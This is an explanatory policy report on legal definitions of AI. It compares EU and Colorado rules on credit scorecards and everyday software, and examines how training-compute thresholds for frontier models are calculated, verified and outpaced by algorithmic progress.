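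| 2 | Which of several prepared options to use | Regression that picks its own variables | Unclear |
| 3 | The structure of the rule | Decision trees | Yes |
| 4 | The features that the rule works with | Neural networks, language models | Yes |

The researchers then built two credit scorecards from the same public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. A scorecard divides each fact about a borrower into bands and gives points for each band. For the first scorecard, an algorithm drew the bands with decision trees and chose which facts to use. For the second, the researchers did both by hand, guided by statistics. Both scorecards used logistic regression for the final weights.

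The two scorecards gave almost the same results. The automated one scored 0.8517 and the manual one 0.8502 at separating defaulters from other borrowers, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Both gave 8 points to a borrower with no payments between 30 and 59 days late. For one such payment, the automated scorecard deducted 13 points and the manual one 14. For two or more, they deducted 28 and 29. But the automated scorecard is at level 3, which is clearly AI, and the manual one is at level 1, where the guidelines may exclude it. Merging a few similar bands by hand would not change the automated scorecard's level, but if an expert replaced the algorithm's bands with new ones, the scorecard could lose its capability to infer.

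A lender could thus escape the law by paying someone to draw the bands by hand, even though an applicant with two late payments would lose nearly the same number of points either way. An expert who draws the bands has at least thought about them, which is a good reason to prefer hand-built scorecards but a poor reason to exempt them from rules meant to protect borrowers.

ICCL reads the Commission's paragraph as excluding regression only where it helps with optimisation, so the Act still covers regression used for decisions about people. This reading fits the purpose of the high-risk list better, and the Commission's distinction between faster computation and changed decision-making supports it. Poretschkin and Naeven report that an earlier draft from the Council of the EU also named logistic regression as a machine-learning technique. But lawmakers removed that reference from the final Act,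 and the Commission kept its disputed paragraph when it adopted the guidelines in July 2025.

The argument resumed in 2026, when the European Commission consulted on how to classify high-risk systems. The general principles in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) require a system to meet the definition of AI before it can count as high-risk, and refer readers to the earlier guidelines on that definition. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* reports that CDT Europe, a digital-rights group, opposed suggestions to leave regression out of the high-risk list. The EU has postponed the duties for listed uses such as credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027, so lenders have some time to find out whether their systems are covered.

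The office company's word processor uses a language model to generate text. The Commission gives language models as an example of machine learning and generated text as an example of an output, so the feature is part of an AI system. Whether that system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, as described in the instructions, contracts and advertising. The company must assess this itself, under the supervision of market surveillance authorities. The 2026 draft treats a provider as intending high-risk uses if it presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not help if the advertising showed a manager using the feature to rank job applicants. It would be safer for the company to describe the feature as a tool for writing letters.

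### Colorado's list of exclusions

Legislators can also exclude everyday programs by naming them. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a law against discrimination by AI systems, used the OECD's wide definition, but most of its duties concerned "high-risk" systems. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about such things as a person's job, loan, housing or health care. The bill excluded eighteen technologies from this category, including calculators, spreadsheets, databases, spell-checking, spam filtering and video games with AI.

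The list of eighteen technologies excluded very little. Each technology lost its exemption if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one, which was also the definition of high-risk. A spreadsheet that kept its exemption would therefore not have been high-risk anyway. The list did offer some reassurance, because the maker of a spell-checker could find its product there without having to work out what "infers" means.

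On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) bases the law's scope on "automated decision-making technology" instead of AI. The term means technology that processes personal data and "uses computation" to produce output that helps someone decide about an individual, whether or not the technology infers anything. The duties apply only when the output "materially influences" a decision in one of seven areas, including lending, employment, housing and insurance.

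The new law therefore covers more techniques than the old one, but it is narrower in other ways. The table shows how both laws apply to the four programs.

| Program | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet formula that refuses loans | Outside, because it does not infer | Covered if it refuses people without human analysis |
| Spam filter | AI, but not high-risk in normal use | Excluded by name |
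| Credit score from logistic regression | High-risk if regression counts as inference | Covered if it materially influences a loan |
| Word processor with a language model | High-risk only if it becomes a substantial factor in a consequential decision | Excluded while people use it solely for tasks such as drafting and summarising for human review |

The list of exempt everyday tools remains, but most of them now stay exempt even when they affect an important decision. This gives the exclusions practical effect but also makes them riskier. A landlord who rejects tenants because of a match in a database could argue that databases are exempt, however decisive the match was. The attorney general can write rules to clarify the law, and a court might consider how the database was used rather than what it is called, but the landlord would still have an argument that was not available under the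 2024 law.

Spreadsheets are exempt only if they require human analysis and don't use machine learning, foundation models or large language models. Legislators did not define machine learning, so the dispute about regression also arises for a lender that keeps its scoring formula in a spreadsheet. Spell-checking is exempt without any such condition, although a modern spell-checker may contain a language model that rewrites whole sentences. A list of product names becomes outdated when makers change the technology inside a product but keep its name.

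### Why advanced models need a second line

A law on lending or hiring applies to a program only if the program meets the law's definition and someone uses it for one of the listed decisions. If the definition is too wide, the list of decisions removes most of the excess. The European Commission expects that "the vast majority" of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act, despite its broad definition. A definition that is too narrow does more damage, since nothing later in the law can cover a scorecard that the definition excludes. People who write rules on use should therefore prefer to err on the wide side, as Colorado's legislators did when they replaced "infers" with "uses computation".

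Rules on advanced models have no such second condition. Developers release general-purpose models before anyone knows all the uses customers will find for them, and the risks in question, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, come from what the models can do. If the OECD definition were the only test, the maker of a spam filter would have to check whether its product could help someone build a bomb. The OECD's reporting framework comes close to this because it reads "advanced AI systems" broadly.

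In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published by the Center for Data Innovation in August 2026, Michelle Lopes Maldonado writes that rules on discrimination and the misuse of data, including Colorado's, "attach to how people use a system, rather than how they build it". She argues that frontier laws, by contrast, should cover only a small number of exceptionally capable models. California's lawmakers set the threshold for frontier models at 10^26 operations of training compute. The EU's lawmakers set a lower threshold of 10^25, above which they presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

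A program below the higher line can do as much harm as one above it, or more. A lender can fit a credit scorecard on an ordinary laptop and may then use it to deny a family a mortgage. The model behind the office company's feature may have taken more than 10^26 operations to train, but it is used to write letters in a word processor.

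## Why was training compute chosen to mark the line, and how is it counted?

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, such as 0.0312 and 41.7. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOPs, a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and California's is ten times as high.

Chipmakers advertise the number of operations a chip can perform per second, whereas training compute is the total number performed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled, so a chip's performance corresponds to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculated that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, the chip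 would need about a thousand years to reach the EU's threshold, which is why developers use thousands of chips at once.

### Two ways to calculate it

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it processes in training, including repeats. A token is a word or part of a word. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, explains the six as the sum of two steps. Predicting a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, and working back through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

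| Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Training compute (C) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The middle row shows the figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues report that a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, only about 6 percent more. The short formula leaves out some of the computation that relates distant words to each other, which matters mainly when the training texts are very long.

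N is easy to get wrong because many models use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. If the model in the last row used 100 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, its training compute would be 1.2 × 10^25, well below California's threshold and just above the EU's. An outsider who knew only the model's total size would overestimate its compute tenfold.

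A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, the top speed of each chip and the average share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. If each chip has a top speed of 300 trillion operations per second and achieves 50 percent of it, the training used about 10^23 operations.

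The hardware method requires no knowledge of the model's design, but it can't distinguish one use of the chips from another. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that their estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The European Commission accepts either method if the developer believes its estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was slightly over 10^25.

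### The argument for using compute

Heim and Koessler argued that training compute was the best available measure for identifying which models governments should examine more closely. Their argument starts from scaling laws, the finding that a model's errors in predicting text fall steadily as its training compute rises. Models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and more people will rely on it, so its failures matter more.

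Compute is also a practical measure because it is a single number that a developer can easily calculate from information it already has. Cutting compute to avoid regulation would usually make the model worse, and because compute is expensive, developers already have a strong reason not to waste it.

A developer also knows roughly how much compute a model will use before training it, because it has to reserve the chips. The European Commission relies on this when it asks developers to estimate their compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. Nobody can test a model's capabilities until it has been trained, or count its users until it has been released.

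Finally, a compute threshold spares small developers, because compute costs money. In March 2024, Jack Clark's *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* estimated that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million on Nvidia's H100 chips, at $2 an hour and 40 percent utilisation. Adding 50 percent for bugs and other failures brought the cost to about $10 million for the EU's threshold and $104 million for the American one. Few university groups or start-ups could spend even $10 million on one training run. But this protection weakens as computing gets cheaper, and Clark already expected the EU's threshold to catch more companies than its lawmakers had anticipated.

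Heim and Koessler wanted governments to use compute only as an "initial filter" for deciding which models to examine more closely. They did not claim that it measures danger well. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would have to tell the government about the model and test it. The test results would then determine which safeguards the model needed. If they showed that the model was harmless, the developer could drop any precautions it had taken in the meantime.

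Under the EU's threshold, the presumption of systemic risk rests on "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer can try to show that its model lacks them, for example with poor benchmark results. However, the European Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model, since in its view the risk remains and the developer still has to manage it.

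A compute threshold handles wrongly included models better than wrongly excluded ones. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer has to do some paperwork and testing, and the error can then be corrected. But a dangerous model below the threshold never undergoes the tests that would reveal the danger. Heim and Koessler left such models partly to other laws, and the EU allows the Commission to designate a model regardless of its compute, though someone has to notice the model first.

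### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

The 10^26 threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Companies had to report any model above that level to the government, along with how they protected its weights and what their red-teaming had found. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's legislators used the same number in Senate Bill 53 eight months later.

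According to Heim and Koessler, the order was aimed at future models. By July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. The EU's lawmakers wanted to cover the best existing models. At that time one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, was officially above 10^25, and outside estimates put GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra there too. The tenfold gap between the two thresholds therefore reflects different aims more than disagreement about how dangerous a given model is.

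Neither number marks a point at which models are known to become dangerous. In 2024, the researcher Sara Hooker objected that neither had a clear scientific justification. Erben and colleagues discuss her critique and agree that regulators should be open about their reasoning. They propose their own justification, that a threshold should pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. This is a sensible aim, but the right threshold then depends on what other developers are doing, so no fixed threshold can achieve it for long.

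The executive order also set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", such as gene and protein sequences. This threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one because such models need far less compute, and some might help people design dangerous organisms. Heim and Koessler doubted that the threshold made sense for specialised tools such as those that predict the shapes of proteins. Researchers had not established scaling laws for these tools, and data quality mattered much more than it did for general models. The tools also took about a hundred times less compute to train, so a threshold low enough to include them would cover many laboratories.

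### The EU's 10^23 and the narrow models outside it

The EU has a separate threshold of 10^23, unrelated to biology, that helps developers decide whether they have a general-purpose AI model at all. The Act gives no way to measure "significant generality", and the European Commission concluded that it could not list all the tasks such a model should be able to do. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission instead treats a model as probably general-purpose if its training compute is greater than 10^23 and it can generate language (written or spoken), or images or video from text.

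The Commission included language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Image and video generators have a narrower range, but they can still produce many kinds of content.

The number comes from a remark in the Act's recitals that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. The Commission looked at eight models of about that size and found that training them had taken between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations. Its earlier working paper had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several of the smaller models in its original sample were unrepresentative, because academics and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research.

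The eight models also show that a larger model can use less training compute than a smaller one. One language model with 3.8 billion parameters is below the threshold, while another with only 600 million is above it because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text. The Commission prefers compute because it combines size and data in one number, but this means a model can fall below the threshold even though it is nearly four times the size mentioned in the recital.

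The Commission also gives examples of models that fall outside the definition even though each took 10^24 operations to train, ten times the threshold:

| What the model does | Meets the indicator? | Why it falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| Plays chess or video games | No | Wrong kind of output, and narrow |
| Models the weather | No | Wrong kind of output, and narrow |
| Transcribes speech | Yes | Narrow |
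| Reads text aloud | Yes | Narrow |
| Sharpens or repairs images | Yes | Narrow |
| Writes songs with lyrics | Yes | Narrow |

In the last four cases the indicator misclassifies the model, so the Commission uses the Act's definition instead. The indicator can also wrongly exclude a model, since one below 10^23 still counts if it is exceptionally versatile. Most developers can therefore rely on the indicator, but those with unusual models still have to argue about generality. A developer whose speech transcriber can also translate and summarise would have to decide for itself how many tasks make a model general.

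### What counts as training

The formula C = 6ND covers the training of one model on one body of data. Developing a model takes much more computing than that, and people disagree about which parts to count. Under the Act's recitals, the total includes computing used for all activities intended to improve a model's capabilities before release, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Pre-training is the main, long training run on a large body of data, and fine-tuning is the shorter training that follows.

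Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, because researchers had derived the scaling laws from it and fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the compute. Developers also fine-tune models so often that measuring the compute every time would be a burden. The argument about size weakened a year later, when Erben and colleagues, including Heim, reported that about 20 percent of the compute for DeepSeek's R1 had gone into training after the main run, to improve its reasoning. They recommended counting all computation that directly changes the final model's parameters, as well as any that produces training material specific to that model.

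The European Commission went further and asked developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities toward its 10^25 threshold. For the 10^23 threshold, it counts only compute that directly changes the parameters. The table compares its rules for the higher threshold with the experts' proposals.

| Type of computing | Counts for the European Commission? | Counts for Erben and colleagues? |
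|---|---|---|
| Main training run and the developer's own fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data | Yes, unless the data are public | No, if other developers could reuse the data |
| Experiments that fail | No | No |
| Training a separate model that teaches or scores this one | No | Usually no |
| Training several models and merging them | Yes, for all of them | Yes, with any shared starting model counted once |
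| Safety tests and other evaluations | No | No |

Developers often train one model on text written by another, called synthetic data. The Commission counts the compute used to generate this text if it is not public, including any the developer discards. Suppose a developer trains the 70-billion-parameter model from the first table, and one trillion of its 15 trillion training tokens are synthetic. The developer generated ten trillion tokens with the 405-billion-parameter model and kept the best tenth. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this took 8.1 × 10^24 operations, more than the 6.3 × 10^24 used to train the smaller model. The total is 1.44 × 10^25, over the EU's threshold.

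If the developer then published the trillion tokens it had kept, the total would presumably fall back to 6.3 × 10^24, although the model would be the same. The Commission leaves out public data because developers may be unable to tell synthetic texts from others on the internet. Erben and colleagues would leave out all reusable synthetic data, partly because the same texts can train many models and partly because it is hard to find out how much computing went into them. They admit that this is hard to reconcile with the recital, which explicitly mentions synthetic data. Their rule would be easier to apply, but it would leave out a growing part of what makes small models good.

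In **reinforcement learning**, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. The attempts can take far more computing than the learning. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to produce each move and about 10^11 to learn from it, so a count of the learning alone would miss more than 99 percent of the work. They would include the attempts, because the moves were useful only for training that version of the program. The Commission's general rule appears to include them too, although its guidelines do not mention such attempts by name. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that they had little evidence on language models, because DeepSeek was the only major developer that had published details of its reasoning training.

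Developers test many ideas on a small scale before the main training run. Neither the Commission nor the experts count the compute used for these tests, because the tests improve the final model only through what people learn from them. This is reasonable, since counting it would give a careful developer a higher total than a careless one with the same model. But these tests can be hard to distinguish from generating synthetic data. If a developer generates a hundred texts and keeps ten, the compute for all hundred counts, but none of it counts if the developer rejects the whole batch as a failed experiment.

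A developer can merge several trained models by averaging their parameters or building them into one larger model. If it merges ten models that each took 10^25 operations to train, the Commission's rule gives 10^26. When the ten become parts of a mixture of experts, Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest, which gives 10^25. They argue that combining models adds much less capability than the sum would imply. They concede that a developer could exploit their rule to hide compute, and say that regulators should reconsider it if that happens.

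All of these totals leave out inference, a large use of computing that happens when a model answers its users. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the existing thresholds and found that none imposes a duty based on inference.

### Who can check the figure

Heim and Koessler listed outside verification as an advantage of compute, but governments in the EU and under the former American order have so far relied on the figures that developers report. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none had set up an independent technical means of checking them. A developer that notifies the European Commission must give its compute estimate to two significant figures and describe its method, and the Commission can ask for more documents.

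The easiest check is to compare the two ways of calculating compute. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than ten times as evidence that a developer had broken the rules. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so this check would catch only a very large lie. A developer that falsified both sets of inputs consistently would also pass.

Cloud companies could provide better evidence, because they already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. But about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, where the EU would need the help of other governments. Some developers also own their data centres or have close ties to the companies that do, and others could divide a training run among several cloud companies.

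Electricity use is harder to hide. It can be a sign that a large computing centre is busy, but Ansari points out that it isn't enough by itself to tell AI training from, say, a climate simulation. Chips that kept a secure count of their own operations would be much more reliable. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and someone could tamper with their readings. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to come into wide enough use.

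Regulators could also check a developer's declared compute against the model's performance. Erben and colleagues would investigate further if the model did much better on benchmarks than the declared figure would suggest. But a developer with an unusually efficient training method would look the same as one that had under-reported its compute. An employee who knows the real figure could settle the question, and EU law already protects people who report breaches of the Act.

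These weaknesses matter most near a threshold. A developer that used 10^27 operations would find it hard to claim fewer than 10^25, but one that used 1.2 × 10^25 could report a figure below that threshold by making a few favourable assumptions about utilisation or synthetic data. The office company is in a worse position than any regulator, because it can ask its supplier whether the model is above a threshold but cannot check the answer.

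## Does a compute line still find the most advanced models?

A compute threshold would work badly if many ordinary models were above it or some of the best were below it, even if every developer reported its training compute honestly. There is now evidence of both problems. The number of models above 10^25 and 10^26 operations grows every year. In December 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that most of the models it had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train.

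### Too many models above the line

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. The forecast uses 296 models from 2017 to 2023, drawn from a database of "notable" AI models kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. A model is notable if, for example, it has more than 1,000 citations, cost over $1 million to train or has a million monthly users.

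The researchers first estimated the total computing used for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of 3.4-fold, an estimate based on chip supply and spending, and 6.3-fold, the past growth of training compute in the database. They gave the lower rate three times the weight, a choice they acknowledged was subjective. They then assumed that 40 percent of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to answering users, running experiments and other work.

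Next they divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest had used 90 percent of the training compute, and this pattern had been fairly stable since 2017. The share used by the largest model had varied much more, so they let it range from 5 to 50 percent. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives the median number of models above each threshold and the range that contained 90 percent of the results.

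| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The counts also grow faster over time. In the median forecast, 22 models pass 10^25 in 2025 and 48 pass it in 2028.

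Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the predicted range, but this evidence is weakened because they based their assumptions partly on those same years. For 2024, which they left out of the fit, the method gave 23 models above 10^25, and Epoch AI had counted 24. That result is more encouraging, although they had set the size of that year's largest model from the data. By April 2025, Epoch AI's count had reached about 30 models above 10^25 and two above 10^26.

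Counting models has become harder since then. In December 2026 Our World in Data published a chart of Epoch AI's database, which held 1,102 notable models. About half had no compute figure, and many of those were the newest leading models. The highest estimate was about 9.4 × 10^26, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so no model with a known estimate had reached 10^27. This fits the forecast that zero to five models would reach 10^27 by the end of 2026, but it is little evidence about the much larger numbers forecast for the lower thresholds.

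The Center for Data Innovation reports that Epoch AI's own projection is roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2027 figure is below Kumar and Manning's median but within their range.

These figures don't measure how many models a law would cover. The totals include, for instance, models available only in China and old models that nobody sells any more. But the database misses models that aren't notable, and the forecast leaves out versions that other companies have modified. The database's omission matters less near the frontier, where a model is expensive enough to count as notable on cost alone.

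Whether 165 models is too many depends on what the threshold is for. Erben and colleagues wanted one that picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and by that standard 10^25 had failed by the end of 2024. The Center for Data Innovation calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. But if the threshold is meant to find dangerous models, a rising count may be correct. A model that can help someone make a weapon in 2026 can still do so in 2028, when dozens of better models exist. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold set relative to the largest training run would cover a steadier number of models, but they leave open whether risk depends on a model's absolute compute or on how its compute compares with the largest model's.

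### Some of the best models below it

According to the Center for Data Innovation, the first model to pass 10^26 was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. It was not clearly the best model even that month. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Grok 3 at 138.7 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month, at 141.6 on an index that combines many benchmarks. The margins of error overlap, so the two were roughly level. Yet Anthropic said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that its model would not count as a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though future models would be much bigger.

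Most Claude models released in 2026 still fell below the threshold, having used less than 10^26 operations. Anthropic disclosed this on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, to OpenAI's proposal that developers limit their own progress by a measure called pretraining loss. Kaplan explained that better algorithms had contributed more than compute to recent gains in capability.

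Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same disclosure on X that day, writing that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, that many had used far less than 10^26 operations, and that this matters for regulation and for attempts to slow AI development. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, covers both statements and reports Kaplan's view that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 operations.

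The figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. This makes it more comparable with the count under California's Senate Bill 53, which also includes later training. The European Commission's count adds private synthetic data, so it could be higher.

Anthropic gave no totals for individual models, and "most" allows exceptions. In the same discussion, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that the largest models, sold under the names Mythos and Fable, did exceed 10^26. Nesov had earlier estimated about 3 × 10^26 for the smaller Opus 4 series, and now thinks several of those models were probably under 10^26. The disclosure therefore shows that some models were below California's threshold when they advanced the frontier, and that a careful outsider could be wrong about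 which ones. It doesn't show that Anthropic's best model was below the threshold.

Under Senate Bill 53, a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is. Anthropic remains a frontier developer if it has trained at least one model above the threshold. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it would include that Claude model. If the office company used such a model for its letter-writing feature, the supplier could truthfully advertise it as one of the best in the world and also tell the company that it isn't a "frontier model" under California law.

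### How fast algorithms lower the compute needed

Developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of training compute by improving model designs, data and training methods. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Few models have taken all the same tests, so they used the overlaps between tests to place models and benchmarks on a single scale of capability and difficulty. They then estimated how quickly the training compute needed for a given level of capability had fallen.

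If C₀ is the compute needed for some capability today, the compute needed after t years at that rate is

C(t) = C₀ / 6^t

Suppose a model needs 3 × 10^26 operations of training before it can usefully help with a certain kind of cyberattack. The table shows how that requirement changes, with a slower rate for comparison.

| Time | Sixfold a year | Threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 |
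| After one year | 5 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^26 |
| After two years | 8.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^25 |

At the sixfold rate, the compute needed for the same capability falls below California's threshold after about seven months and below the EU's after about 23. After two years, a developer needs only one thirty-sixth of the original compute, and neither threshold would cover a new model with that capability. At the threefold rate, the compute needed would take about three years to fall below the EU's threshold.

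The example probably overstates the speed, because some algorithmic improvements help large training runs more than small ones. Using invented numbers, Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, supposes that a mixture-of-experts design makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A rate of improvement measured on ever larger models would then be too high for someone trying to reproduce an old capability with a smaller run.

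Other evidence suggests that progress has sped up since Ho and colleagues' estimate. Cotra and Denain analysed 13 OpenAI models for METR, which evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text after its main training run, so lower is better. OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. But the models' capability scores did not accelerate as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, and researchers disagree about why.

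METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative, so readers can't check much of the estimate.

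### Where the rest of the compute goes

As algorithms improve, developers can match an older model's capabilities with less compute, eventually with less than a fixed threshold. This doesn't fully explain why a frontier model would fall below the threshold, because a developer could combine better algorithms with a larger training run. Our World in Data reports that the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. If every leading developer had kept up that growth, their best models would have stayed well above 10^26 operations.

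Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Clark estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost $104 million. At that price, the quarter's spending would have paid for almost a hundred such runs. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, but much of it goes to uses other than a single large training run.

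Compute used for experiments doesn't count toward a model's total. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how the large companies use a great deal of compute to test training methods before they commit to an expensive run. A rich developer can therefore run many of these tests, find a more efficient method and then train a better model with less counted compute. Transformer contrasts this with xAI's Grok 4, which had more pretraining data than any earlier model but wasn't markedly better than smaller rivals.

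Reinforcement learning has also weakened the link between a model's main training run and its final capability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the following comparison from Kaplan's reply to OpenAI. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
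| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three OpenAI models were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o after much more reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of them and still scored well below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. The two companies measure loss on different data, so losses can be compared only within a company.

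These figures are a problem mainly for anyone who counts only the main training run, as Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024. A total that includes reinforcement learning, like the EU's or California's, would count the extra training. It could still understate a model's capability if an operation used for reinforcement learning adds more capability than one used for pretraining, but the figures don't show whether it does. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

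A model can also give better answers by computing for longer on each question. Reasoning models do this after training has finished, by writing out intermediate steps, trying several approaches and checking their work. No threshold counts this compute. The office company could improve the letters from its word processor by paying its supplier for longer reasoning on each request, without changing the model's training compute.

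It is hard to tell how much of the recent progress comes from this. The rise from GPT-4o to o1 came from both reinforcement learning and longer answers, and the scores don't separate the two. Epoch AI scores o3 at 146.8 and o3-pro, a version that reasons for longer, at 148.8, a difference well within the margin of error. Extra reasoning seems to add less once a model already does a lot of it, at least on these benchmarks.

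### Hooker's critique and the defence of a first filter

Much of the case against compute thresholds comes from Sara Hooker's July 2024 paper, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, so governments that set a fixed threshold were overestimating their ability to predict what models of a given size could do. Small new models repeatedly outperformed large older ones, and developers were finding many ways to improve a model without a bigger training run. For example, much smaller models outperformed Falcon-180B, which has 180 billion parameters, within a year.

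Later evidence supports most of this. On Epoch AI's index, Falcon-180B scores 111.3 and Llama 3-8B, which came out seven months later with 8 billion parameters, scores 116.6. The pattern continued after Hooker wrote. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, was well above the EU's threshold in July 2024 and scores 127.7. Google's Gemma 3 27B scores 130.7, about the same given the margins of error, and appeared in March 2025. By the formula C = 6ND, a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 62 trillion tokens to reach 10^25, four times as many as Meta used for Llama, so Gemma was almost certainly below the threshold. (Part of the saving in small models often comes from training them on a larger model's output.)

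Hooker was also right to expect trouble from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which had barely begun to affect the leading models in July 2024. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, two months later.

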